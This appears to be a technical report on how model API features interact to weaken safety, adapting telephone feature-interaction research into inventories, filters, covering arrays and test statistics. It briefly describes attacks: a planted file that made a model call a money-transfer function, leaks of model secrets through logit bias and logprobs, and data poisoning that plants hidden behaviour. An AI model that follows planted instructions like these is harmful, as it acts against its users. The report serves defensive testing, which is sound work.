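*A taxonomy for identifying requirement interactions in software systems* (Shehata, Eberlein and Fapojuwo, 2007) suggests a form for such a list. It divides a system into properties it must preserve, behaviours, and resources. For each behaviour, the engineer records the required starting state, the triggering event, the action, and the resulting state. In a model API, the safety requirements are properties to preserve, the features are behaviours, and the resources include the conversation and the token scores.

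The table adapts this to the five features and to two kinds of returned data that caused trouble in the published cases.

| Feature | Reads | Changes | Returns | When it acts | Who controls it | Safeguard it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning endpoint | The developer's examples | The model's weights | A private model and training figures | Before any request | The developer picks the data, the provider runs the training | Checks on the data and the finished model |
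| Prefill | The developer's opening words | The text the model continues | Nothing extra | Before the first token | The developer | The model's ability to stop partway through a harmful reply |
| Logit bias | Tokens and numbers from the developer | The token scores | Nothing extra | At every token | The developer, within a range the provider sets | Limits on what the API returns about the scores |
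| Structured output | A schema | Which tokens the model may use | A reply in a fixed format | At every token | The developer | A separate signal for refusals |
| Tool calling | A list of tools, then their results | The conversation, and sometimes outside systems | A tool call | During the reply and after each result | Whoever runs the tool | Checks or approval before the action |
| Logprobs | The token scores | Nothing | Up to 20 logprobs per position | At every token | The developer asks, the provider sets the limit | Calculating them without the developer's bias |
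| Thinking block | The model's reasoning | What the model can use on the next turn | An encrypted record | Between turns | The provider encrypts it, the developer sends it back | Encryption, and a check that earlier messages are the same |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the team that builds a feature may not know which safeguard it depends on. People writing a specification for prefill, for example, had no obvious reason to mention refusals. A provider should therefore also list its safeguards and the assumptions behind each one. Safety training may rely on the model generating its own opening words, and a one-off test of a fine-tuned model relies on the API staying the same.

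### Billing, storage and resellers

Telephone companies knew that features interfered with billing but generally thought the problem too minor to fix. Calder and colleagues expected that view to change once several companies supplied parts of the same service, and they recommended treating billing as part of what each feature does. A bill can reveal information, as it did with Alice's withheld number. A safeguard can also change what a customer pays, for example when the API drops Claude's thinking blocks and Claude uses more tokens as a result.

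Storage belongs on the list for similar reasons. Uploaded files, saved conversations and encryption keys last longer than a single request. A storage setting can also determine whether a feature is available, as Anthropic's rule on customer-managed encryption keys does for structured output.

Resellers make the list longer because a model's features and rules can depend on who sells it. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft have different schedules for ending fine-tuning on some of the same models. A provider that lists only its own endpoint would leave out resellers' customers.

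Calder and colleagues describe four places where interactions can occur once outside companies build on a telephone network through an API: inside the core network, between the network and the API, between two functions of the API, and between the outside companies' own services. A model provider can examine its equivalents of the first three using its own documentation and code. It knows much less about the fourth, because competing companies keep product details private and new products appear all the time. Calder and colleagues thought that only checks on the running system could handle clashes between different companies' services.

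### Lists of causes

Engineers can search an inventory for known causes of trouble before they run any tests. Nhlabatsi and colleagues take five causes from work by E. J. Cameron and others on telephones:

- Two features respond to the same condition.
- Their requirements are inconsistent.
- Their users have conflicting goals.
- They compete for a resource.
- One breaks an assumption that the other depends on.

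Zave's longer list overlaps with this one, and some of her examples are close to the API cases. In one, Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his real email address, and later switches on an automatic reply. The remailer passes Alice's next message to his real address, the automatic reply is sent from there, and Alice learns who Bob is. The automatic reply depends on the assumption that anyone who can write to an address may know whose it is, and the remailer makes that assumption false.

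Assumptions can also become false when the technology changes. Zave describes a call waiting feature that cuts off everything passing between the customer and the caller on hold. That was sensible when calls carried only voice, but on a videophone it also stops the video, which could have continued.

Two features can conflict over a resource without trying to use it at the same time. Blair and colleagues describe a mobile device with one program that saves power and another that manages the network connection. When the battery runs low, the first program prompts applications to stop using the network. The second then detects the spare capacity and prompts them to use it.

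Another of Zave's causes is an overloaded signal, which is a signal with two meanings. For example, many voicemail systems use the # key as a command, but when a traveller reaches voicemail with a calling card, pressing # makes the calling card feature end the call. Zave thought that internet telephony would ease only this cause on her list. The problem has returned in a more serious form with language models, because they process instructions and data as the same kind of text. The planted file that made GPT-4 call a money-transfer function was an overloaded signal.

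### Lists of types

A second kind of list describes what happens when features interact. Shehata and colleagues name 29 types of interaction, each with a guideline for detecting it. Some of the guidelines are precise enough to apply directly to an inventory. For instance, two behaviours conflict if they need the same starting state and trigger but lead to different next states, as call waiting and call forwarding on busy do.

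Nhlabatsi and colleagues started from nine of Shehata's types, merged several and dropped one. The one they dropped was dependence, where a feature cannot work unless another does, because an interaction requires both features to work alone. This left five types, which they illustrate mostly with an automated house:

- **Non-determinism:** a security feature and an entertainment feature both need the same video recorder, and nothing determines which one gets it.
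- **Negative impact:** one feature opens a window to let in fresh air, which spoils another feature's attempt to hold the room at 25°C.
- **Invocation order:** closing a door and then locking it works, but locking it first leaves the bolt sticking out, so the door cannot close.
- **Bypass:** a burglar alarm's siren draws so much electricity that a power-saving feature switches it off.
- **Looping:** the burglar alarm shuts the windows, the room warms up, and the cooling feature opens the windows and starts a fan. The alarm mistakes the fan's movement for a burglar and shuts the windows again.

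The published API cases fit the causes fairly well and the types rather badly.

| Case | Cause | Type | Fit with the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output with citations | Inconsistent requirements for the same text | Non-determinism | Good |
| A refusal with a developer's schema | Two responses to the same request | Bypass | Good, and Anthropic intended it |
| Logit bias with logprobs | Both use the token scores | Invocation order | Partial: the order decides which logprobs the API returns, but both features work either way |
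| Edited conversations with thinking blocks | A broken assumption that earlier messages stay the same | None of the five | Poor: both features work, and the provider loses a secret |
| Uploaded files with function calling | An overloaded signal | None of the five | Poor: one feature sets off the other, but neither fails and there is no loop |
| Fine-tuning on partly insecure code, with a code-like format | A broken assumption that tests in free text cover other formats | None of the five | Poor: the behaviour comes from what the model learned |

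Most of the five types describe one feature blocking, weakening or overriding another. In a leak, both features usually work as intended, and looping is the only type that allows for this. The larger taxonomy has a category for a behaviour that conflicts with a property the system must preserve, but it compares only two items at a time, and a leak through logit bias and logprobs involves three, two behaviours and one property.

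Causes are therefore more useful than types for deciding where to look. Recording types still helps testers know what to watch for. A tester who suspects an order problem, for example, needs to try both orders. Shehata and colleagues left remedies out of their taxonomy because the right remedy depends on the kind of system and on what the people involved want.

### Filtering the combinations

The seven rows of the inventory make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and an inventory of a real API would have many more rows. Testing a language model properly can take thousands of runs for each combination. Telephone researchers faced the same problem and used filtering, a quick first pass that discards unlikely combinations so that engineers can study the rest in detail.

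The inventory supports a simple filter. Let R be the set of things a feature reads and C the set of things it changes. The provider marks features 1 and 2 for study if either changes something that the other reads or changes:

C₁ ∩ (R₂ ∪ C₂) ≠ ∅ or C₂ ∩ R₁ ≠ ∅

Here ∩ means "what both sets contain", ∪ means "what either set contains", and ≠ ∅ means "is not empty". Logit bias changes the token scores and the logprobs feature reads them, so this filter would have marked the pair that Carlini and colleagues exploited in 2024. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) applies much the same idea to program code, marking two features when one sets a variable that the other uses, but not when both only use it.

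A provider can reasonably ignore read-only features when looking for bugs, but ignoring them is risky when protecting secrets. Ellis and colleagues combined logprobs and response times to estimate a model's size, although neither changes anything. To protect secrets, a provider needs a second rule that marks any two pieces of returned data that depend on the same secret.

A third rule should be to mark any pair in which one feature can break an assumption listed in the other's last column. For example, developers' edits to a conversation could break the assumption behind thinking blocks.

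The 2019 method looks only at pairs of features, because a three-way interaction in code shows up as a chain in which the first feature shares a variable with the second, and the second shares another with the third. The three parts of Willison's rule are similarly connected, through the model's context. A filter that looks at pairs can therefore find such a group of three, but the provider still has to join the marked pairs into chains and test each chain as a whole, because each pair can be safe by itself.

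The result also depends on how finely the provider divides its resources. If "the reply" counts as one resource, all five features affect it, so the filter marks all ten pairs and saves no work. If the divisions are too fine, the filter can miss a real connection. A wrongly marked pair adds some testing time, but nobody will look again at a pair that the filter wrongly discards. Nhlabatsi and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that the rules in one such two-stage method were complete, so the method could not guarantee finding every interaction.

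There is little evidence that filtering works in industry. Calder and colleagues' 2002 review lists six entries that use it, of which two report trials at industrial scale, three report case studies, and one reports no experiment. The review calls filtering the preferred framework among the software engineering methods, but concludes that there is "insufficient evidence published to draw strong conclusions" about those methods as a group. Tests across the field mostly used known interactions, so they provide little evidence about finding new ones. Companies were also reluctant to discuss their methods, so some may have had better results than they published.

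After filtering, a provider can choose which marked pairs to study first by ranking them on how likely an interaction is and how much damage it would do. This ranking depends on judgement, because Nhlabatsi and colleagues found no systematic way to measure either. The provider should also keep the results of each study. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) describes a catalogue of telephone features that records which ones exclude each other and which must come first. For instance, if do-not-disturb comes before call logging, a blocked call is not logged.

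### The ten pairs

The next table shows what the studies and provider documents discussed so far report about each pair of the five features. It does not cover all published work, and an entry without a finding does not mean anyone has tested the pair and found it safe.

| Pair | Finding or documented limit |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and prefill | No public finding cited |
| Fine-tuning and logit bias | No public finding cited |
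| Fine-tuning and structured output | OpenAI's API returns an error if the schema uses certain limits |
| Fine-tuning and tool calling | No public finding cited |
| Prefill and logit bias | No public finding cited |
| Prefill and structured output | Anthropic lists them as incompatible |
| Prefill and tool calling | No public finding cited |
| Logit bias and structured output | No public finding cited |
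| Logit bias and tool calling | No public finding cited |
| Structured output and tool calling | OpenAI warned in 2024 that parallel tool calls may not fit the schema |

The three entries with findings all concern compatibility or format, and none describes harm. Two studies come close to providing findings for other entries, but Pelrine and colleagues did not combine fine-tuning with function calling, and Dubiński and colleagues did not use structured output.

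The best-documented harmful combinations are missing from the table because each involves something outside the five: logprobs, thinking blocks or uploaded files.

### Can a list predict an interaction?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an inventory of API features can predict harmful combinations. The closest evidence comes from Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, who studied a similar problem in machine learning, where a defence against one risk can make another worse. For example, adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool, but also makes it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

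Duddu and colleagues covered seven defences and eight risks, which make 56 pairs. They proposed that most side effects come from two shared causes: overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation of individual records. They then listed factors that influence these causes, such as model size and the number of attributes in each record. From earlier research, they noted whether each factor rises or falls with each defence, and whether each risk rises or falls with the factor.

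To predict how a defence affects a risk, a researcher finds a factor that both share. The defence should increase the risk if both are related to the factor in the same direction, and reduce it if they are related in opposite directions. When factors lead to conflicting predictions, the researcher uses expert knowledge to pick the most important factor, and then tests the prediction.

Earlier work had left 14 of the 56 pairs unexplored, and Duddu and colleagues tested two of them on census data. In the first test, they predicted that making a model treat groups of people equally would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the records the model receives. With ten attributes per record, the attacker's average error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes there was almost no difference, as they had also predicted.

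The second prediction was that explaining a model's decisions would reveal facts about its training data, such as the proportion of women. An attacker who saw only the explanations usually guessed better than chance. As predicted, the attack worked better on larger models and worse when records had more attributes. These results show that explanations leak this information, but not that adding them strengthens an existing attack, because the comparison was with random guessing rather than with an attacker who saw the model's ordinary predictions.

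Two correct predictions are encouraging but weak evidence, since coin tosses would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The predictions were also correct on details about attributes and model size, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but Duddu and colleagues chose these pairs because they already had convenient software for them. The method's predictions also matched most of the known interactions, but much of the information behind the method came from the same literature. Duddu and colleagues say the method does not cover 11 of the 42 pairs that others had already studied, usually because the defence and the risk share too few factors.

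Later measurements were less clear. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested whether adversarial training affects an attacker's ability to infer a person's race or sex. The shared factors had suggested a decrease, although Duddu and colleagues had warned that another factor might matter more. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two percentage points for both attributes, which Waheed and colleagues considered too small to count. On a set of face photographs, accuracy for race rose from about 67% to 72% at one training setting but was 68% at a stronger one, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. They could not tell whether adversarial training had any effect.

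They also tested one of the 11 pairs that the earlier method could not settle, this time on a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The defence was differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. The risk was poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that give the model a hidden behaviour. With 67 poisoned examples out of 67,349, the attack worked 98.9% of the time without the defence and 2.0% of the time under the stricter of two privacy settings. With 673 poisoned examples, the attack worked half the time despite the defence, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6% of the time. A list that recorded only whether the defence raises or lowers the risk could not describe this pair correctly, because the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples.

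## Testing combinations before release

Twelve features that a developer can turn on or off allow 2¹² = 4,096 configurations. The features form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Real software has many more settings. *Pimp My LLM* (Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2026) counts about 9.37 trillion valid configurations of the text-generation settings in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. That count includes only a few values for each numerical setting.

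A provider can't test every configuration, but each test covers many pairs of features at once. A pair has four possible settings: both off, both on, only the first on, and only the second on. Pairwise testing uses a set of configurations, called a covering array, in which every pair appears in all four settings. For 12 features, 7 configurations are enough, according to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). Covering every group of three features takes 15 configurations, and covering every group of four takes 24.

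### How a covering array works

This array covers every pair of the five main features in six tests. Testing all their configurations would take 32.

| Test | Prefill | Structured output | Fine-tuning | Logit bias | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | On | On | Off |
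| 6 | Off | Off | On | On | On |

All features are off in the first test. Each feature is on in three of the other five tests, and no two features are on in the same set of three. Every pair of features is on together at least once, because any two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap. Each feature in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off, because their sets differ.

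The seven-test array for twelve features works the same way, except that each feature is on in four of the last six tests. There are 15 ways to choose four tests from six, so seven tests would be enough for up to 15 features.

The number of tests needed grows slowly as features are added, but much faster as each feature gains more possible values. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the number of tests as roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of features, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of features tested together. For pairs, going from two values per feature to ten multiplies vᵗ by 25.

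### How many features a real failure needs

Pairwise testing works well only if few failures need three or more features at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) looked at 329 error reports from a scientific database that NASA was developing. They counted how many conditions each failure required and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide also gives figures for network security software.

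| System | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Share of multi-condition failures that needed only two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 78% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 66% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 54% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 48% |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out failures that need only one condition, because they are not interactions and a tester would find them by trying each feature alone. Pairwise tests would have triggered about nine-tenths of the remaining failures in the medical devices, but only about half of those in the web server.

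The records are also incomplete. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. Failures that nobody had found are missing from all the studies, and a failure that needs five unusual settings is especially likely to go unnoticed. However, some of the browser and server reports were unclear, and the researchers counted conditions that may not have mattered, which would make their counts too high. In the 2010 guide, 93% of 3,045 reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities (flaws that let somebody make a system unavailable) needed one condition, and 99% needed at most two.

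Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their argument to software whose inputs each have a small set of possible values and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. A model API meets neither condition. Developers can supply an unlimited variety of schemas and training sets, and the model's behaviour in a long conversation with tools depends on the sequence of earlier messages and tool results.

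Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, counted features instead of conditions in four programs. All four had interactions among three or more features. Some in the Linux kernel involved more than 30, but these were blocks of code that are present only under a particular set of options, which need not cause any trouble. In the two programs where the researchers looked at faults or performance, interactions among many features were rare. The results are preliminary, and the researchers measured a different kind of interaction in each program. They also warn that mature software can be misleading, because its engineers may already have fixed many interactions.

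### Trials on AI models

In *M$^3$-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they made 20 altered versions of the picture and 20 of the question's wording, then tried all 400 combinations. In one case, a slight blur and a few misread characters each left the model's answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown".

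Two of the four models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. On 26% to 29% of the questions where these models passed all 40 single-change tests, they failed at least one combined test. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average over all tests would have made them look almost perfect.

Wan and Wang had run every combination, so they could compare ways of choosing just 25 to test. Pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Covering arrays give every pair equal priority, so a provider with records of earlier failures can do better by starting with combinations similar to those that failed. The study counted wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and it tested changes such as blurring a picture,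 which are not API features, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

Some failures depend on the order of events. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) rearranged the answers to multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six of those orders are enough to cover every relative order of any three answers. In several cases the model gave a different answer for at least half of the rearranged versions. A provider could make a similar list of orders for events in a conversation, such as uploading a file, connecting a tool and editing an earlier message.

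Zine and colleagues used pairwise testing on actual model settings to measure energy use, speed and accuracy. None of these trials measured whether combining API features makes harmful replies more common.

### Measuring an interaction

Apel and colleagues treated plugins in the Apache web server as interacting when their combined effect on performance differed from the sum of their separate effects. A provider can test for interactions between API features in the same way, measuring the rate of harmful replies instead of performance. The rates below are invented.

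| | Second feature off | Second feature on |
|---|---|---|
| First feature off | 1% | 2% |
| First feature on | 2% | 8% |

Each feature alone adds one percentage point to the base rate of 1%. If their effects simply added up, the combination would have a rate of 3%. The excess over that figure is

I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 8 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 5 percentage points,

where the two small digits show whether the first and second features are on (1) or off (0). With n independent trials in each of the four cells, an approximate 95% interval is

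I ± 1.96 √(Σ p(1 − p) / n),

where the sum runs over the four cells. With 1,000 trials per cell, the interval runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. With 100 per cell, it runs from about −1.9 to 11.9, which includes zero, so the tester can't tell whether there is an interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting this one, the tester needs roughly 390 trials per cell. If all four rates were a tenth as high, the figure would be about 4,000.

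Testers can also predict the combined rate by multiplying the effects instead of adding them. Each feature in the example doubles the base rate of 1%, so multiplying gives 1% × 2 × 2 = 4%, while adding gives 3%. If the real combined rate were 3.5%, a tester who added would report that the features make each other worse, and a tester who multiplied would report that they partly cancel out.

Multiplying can be natural when two features both shift the same token's logit, because adding to a logit multiplies the token's odds. For judging harm, the additive measure is usually more useful, since an excess of five percentage points means 50 extra harmful replies per 1,000 requests. It can also be easier to estimate. In the original example, the combined rate is twice the multiplicative prediction, but with 1,000 trials per cell, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 4.9. The interval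 is wide because the ratio depends heavily on the cell with both features off, which would contain only about ten failures. A provider should choose the measure before it sees the results, and publish all four rates so that others can calculate either one.

Testing many pairs produces false alarms. At 95% confidence, about three of the 66 intervals would exclude zero even if no pair interacted. The tester can reduce false alarms by dividing the 5% chance of error among the 66 pairs, but this widens the interval in the example to about 1.3 to 8.7 points. Measuring all the pairs also takes 79 configurations: the base service, each of the twelve features alone and the 66 pairs. At 1,000 trials each, the total is 79,000, compared with 7,000 for the covering array.

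A test that finds no failures still needs a confidence interval. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 0.3%, so finding no failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with roughly 3,000 failures in a million requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

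All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Running 100 requests ten times each gives less information than running 1,000 different requests once each, because a model often responds to the same request in the same way, as Larsen's models did.

### A careful test of token rules

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of statistics to software that runs language models in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*. Speculative decoding speeds up replies by using a quick method to draft several tokens, which the main model checks together, keeping those it accepts. If the software does this correctly, every possible reply keeps the same probability. Rules that act on the token scores, such as logit bias or a required format, are supposed to work the same way with or without drafts.

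The researchers compared outputs with speculative decoding on and off in 26 configurations, with 200,000 draws for each setting. They used tiny models with vocabularies of seven to ten tokens, so they could also calculate the correct probabilities directly. They chose the events to compare and the thresholds in advance, and divided the allowed chance of error among all the comparisons.

Ding and colleagues confirmed two causes of problems when speculative decoding is combined with rules that control a model's output. Some rules read drafted tokens that the model had not yet accepted, and others updated their stored state for drafts that the model later rejected. In one library, a rule that sets a minimum reply length counted unaccepted drafts, so it could allow the reply to end too early. For one prompt on a larger model, turning speculative decoding on or off changed the probability of a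 particular first token by at least 60 percentage points. The researchers chose that prompt after a pilot run, so the figure doesn't show how common such large differences are.

These are functional faults, and the study didn't look for harmful content. Still, developers may not know that a provider is using speculative decoding, so providers should include their own speed settings when they test combinations. The study also found that choosing configurations based on knowledge of the software uncovered no more causes than choosing at random from the same families of features, which is a reason to be cautious about relying heavily on filtering.

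### How a clean result can mislead

In a covering array, a feature marked "on" can cover very different cases. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned two of their private models on harmless data, and one answered most harmful requests while the other answered almost none. Both would be marked as having fine-tuning on, but testing one would not have reliably predicted the other's behavior.

Testers usually sort values into groups that should behave alike and test one value from each. The number of tests still grows quickly. Four groups of schemas and four groups of training sets need at least 16 tests to cover every pair. Values in the same group may also behave differently, so testing only the most extreme one can miss failures in the others. In Wan and Wang's tests on the Qwen models, 11% to 14% of the questions that had passed every single-change test and the 25 strongest combinations failed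 in a weaker combination.

Rejected requests leave other gaps in coverage. Suppose a provider runs the six tests in the array above, and its API refuses to combine prefill with structured output, as Anthropic's does. Tests 3 and 4 then return errors. Test 3 was the only one that combined structured output with tool calling, and test 4 was the only one that combined prefill with fine-tuning. If the provider counts errors as passes, it will believe it has tested two pairs that never reached the model.

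Turning off prefill in test 3 and structured output in test 4 is an easy fix that gives six valid tests covering every permitted setting of every pair. Larger systems need software to do this, and NIST's free tool ACTS can handle such restrictions. A system can have many of them. vLLM's *Features* tabulates the compatibility of 15 features of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Of the 105 pairs, 26 do not work together, three work only partly, and nine have an unknown status.

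Features that an API silently ignores are harder to notice than errors. Anthropic's compatibility layer for OpenAI software ignores logit bias, so a tester could try all four combinations of logit bias and another feature, each on or off, without ever applying a bias. Ding and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by counting the drafts and calling a test inconclusive if there were none. A provider can have its servers record which features took effect in each request.

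When a test in a covering array fails, the cause is often unclear. Three features are on in test 2, so the failure could come from any one of them, any two, or all three. Running the six missing combinations would show which. In the seven-test array for twelve features, a typical test has about eight on, which gives 28 pairs that could be the cause. The tester can turn the eight off one at a time and see when the failure rate drops, but the results can be hard to interpret if the failure has more than one cause. When replies vary randomly, each step also needs hundreds of trials.

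A test can include a harmful pair of features and still pass. This happens when the pair causes harm only while a third feature is off, and the only test that includes the pair has that third feature on.

Average failure rates are less informative about attackers, who don't choose requests at random. A failure rate of 8% could mean that every request fails 8% of the time, or that 8% of requests always fail. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those requests will succeed every time. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a failure rate of 0.3%, 1,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester could still see no failures in 1,000 trials at that rate. Providers therefore need people or programs that deliberately search for failures, and should report the results separately from the measured rates.

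### Designing the tests

Providers can test many safety requirements without any harmful text. To check for leaks, a provider can put an invented customer record with a unique code in a test database and search the outputs for that code. To check for unauthorised actions, it can replace a payment tool with a harmless copy that only records the call. Pelrine and colleagues did something similar with their invented money-transfer function. These tests also avoid much of the uncertainty about labels, because the provider only has to check whether the code appeared or the tool was called.

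Refusals are harder to test this way. A provider can give the model an innocent rule, such as declining to discuss a fictional product, and check whether it can still decline with various features turned on. This easily finds formats in which the model can't express a refusal. However, a model may treat an innocent rule differently from a dangerous request, so the provider still needs a restricted set of dangerous test requests. It should pair these with similar but harmless ones to check whether a combination makes the model refuse too much.

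The four cells should use the same requests, the same version of the model and the same number of trials. The trials should run in random order so that a change in the service partway through isn't mistaken for an effect of one feature. Unless the format reveals it, whoever labels the replies shouldn't know which cell they came from. The provider also needs to check a sample of labels from each cell. If a judge model is accurate on ordinary text and on each feature alone, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies in the combined format, the results would show an interaction of about five percentage points even if none existed.

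A provider can begin with a covering array that leaves out combinations the API doesn't allow, then run the four-cell comparison on any pair that looks suspicious or could do serious damage. Groups of three are worth testing separately when the requirement gives a reason to, as with private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Measuring a three-way interaction takes eight cells, because the tester needs results with none of the features, each feature alone, each pair, and all three together.

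Testers should repeat the tests that gave the worst results, using fresh trials. The highest of many measured rates is probably high partly by chance. This kind of selection probably inflated the rate Betley and colleagues reported for their eight chosen questions. Ding and colleagues ran their confirmation tests with a million fresh draws, and also tested a repaired version of the software to check that they had identified the cause.

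### What formal verification can add

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of cases. A model checker is a program that explores every state of a mathematical model of a system. If a property is false, the checker returns a sequence of steps that violates it. For the property "Alice's line never connects to Carol's", it would return the case in which Alice calls Bob while Bob's line is busy. If the property is true, the proof covers rare timings that a tester might never try.

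Few of the methods that Calder and colleagues reviewed could check every case, mainly because of state explosion. If a telephone can be in ten states, four telephones have 10,000 combined states and eight have 100 million, before anyone adds a feature. Researchers reduced these numbers with methods such as treating similar telephones as interchangeable.

A proof also applies only to the model of the system, which engineers had to write themselves, often for exchanges with poor documentation. A new feature usually changed the base service too. Calder and colleagues thought most of the published results still only showed that the method could work. But they found that writing a formal description forced engineers to state assumptions they had left vague, which is useful even if nobody completes the proof.

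Nobody can prove in this way that a language model's replies are harmless, because there is no exact definition of a harmless reply and the number of possible texts is enormous. The software around the model is a better candidate. Request checks and permissions follow definite rules, such as:

- The API rejects every request that combines two incompatible features.
- An account without approval never reaches a restricted model.
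- A thinking block works only in the account that created it or in a linked one.
- The returned logprobs do not depend on the developer's logit bias.

Some of these rules can be checked by testing every case instead of writing a proof. For example, twelve on/off features, three account types and four models make 49,152 cases. A computer can run all of them through the request checks without generating any replies, so there is no need to sample. Formal verification becomes useful when a rule has to hold for an unlimited number of inputs, such as conversations of any length.

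The provider still has to choose the right rule to prove. Proving that logit bias does not affect the returned logprobs would not have ruled out the leak that Chen and Gong found, because their method works without logprobs.

The running software also has to meet the proof's conditions. Ding and colleagues prove that speculative decoding leaves the probabilities of replies unchanged under certain conditions, including that every token rule receives exactly the text it would receive in ordinary decoding. The faults they found were in programs that broke this condition, and confirming them required tests of the real software.

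## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

Once tests confirm that two features cause harm together, the provider has to change something, a step telephone researchers called resolution. In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993) distinguish resolution from avoidance (preventing unwanted interactions) and detection (finding those that exist). They reviewed the methods of the time and judged them all partial solutions.

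A model provider has about six remedies. It can reject requests that combine the features, change one feature so that it no longer affects the other, give one priority over the other, limit a feature to vetted accounts, withdraw a feature, or retrain the model. Some of these also help prevent undiscovered failures, because they block combinations that nobody has tested.

### What each remedy protects and breaks

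A provider can reject a combination by having the API return an error when a request uses both features, while each still works alone. The provider can add such a rule quickly and check it against every combination of settings. The rule can also be narrow. For example, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, developers can turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5 except at the two highest effort levels. Rejection breaks programs that need both features for harmless reasons. It is a poor choice if the harm continues anyway, which can happen when the features act in different requests within one session and the rule checks each request separately.

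Changing one feature is less disruptive. After OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs, programs that relied on the old effect could keep running but got different numbers, so their owners might not notice for some time. A slower method may still cause the same harm, as Chen and Gong showed for logit bias.

Vetting keeps a feature available to people with a good use for it. In 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* directed customers who needed the full text of Claude 4's reasoning to the sales team, while other customers got a summary. Vetting takes staff time and favours organisations that already have contracts and lawyers. Vetting is failing if honest applicants wait for months, or if approved accounts turn up in abuse investigations. The second is a real possibility, because the copying campaigns that Anthropic described used fraudulent accounts.

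Withdrawing a feature protects against the most combinations. Five on/off features give 32 possible configurations. Rejecting one pair rules out eight, and withdrawing one feature rules out 16, including untested combinations. Withdrawal also ends every harmless use of the feature. If many developers imitate the feature in their own software, or stay on an older model that still has it, the provider has probably underestimated how much they needed it.

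Retraining doesn't change the API, so developers don't have to rewrite anything, and resellers' customers get the same protection. But it takes longer, and the provider can only estimate how well it worked. Chen and colleagues' first attempt made a model refuse harmless questions, and Dubiński and colleagues' extra training worked less well in the code-like format than in free text. A provider that tested too narrowly after retraining could miss either problem.

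### Ranking features and fixing their order

Ranking is the remedy that telephone researchers developed furthest, because the obvious alternative was so laborious. Atlee (2014), in *Feature Modularity*, lists four ways to fix an unwanted interaction: repair a faulty feature, disallow the combination, write an exception, or add a new feature that handles the conflict. With exceptions, a feature's description grows like this:

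F₁ = f₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + eₙ

Here f₁ is the feature's purpose, and each e is an exception for one of the other features. A telephone system could have more than 1,000 features, so a single description might need hundreds of exceptions. Atlee credits Zave with naming this problem "death by exceptions".

Ranking features by priority lets engineers add new ones without changing old ones, as in Zave's example of features for a busy phone line. Suppose feature B₁ acts on condition E₁, and engineers add B₂, which acts on condition E₂ and should take priority if both are true. Without ranking, they have to change B₁'s condition to "E₁ and not E₂", and change it again when they add B₃.

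In December 1996, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived Distributed Feature Composition, an architecture based on a similar idea. Each feature is a separate module, and the modules form a line. A message about a call goes to the first module, which can act on it, change it, stop it or pass it to the next. A module doesn't need information about which others are in the line. Earlier modules have priority because they can stop a message before it reaches later ones.

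In one of Zave's examples of a bad interaction, call blocking plays a ringing tone to an unwelcome caller without ringing any phone, and voicemail then treats the call as unanswered and prompts the caller to leave a message. If incoming calls reach call blocking first and it stops the unwelcome ones, those calls never reach voicemail. If incoming calls reach voicemail first, voicemail is still active when the unwelcome call goes unanswered, and it takes the message.

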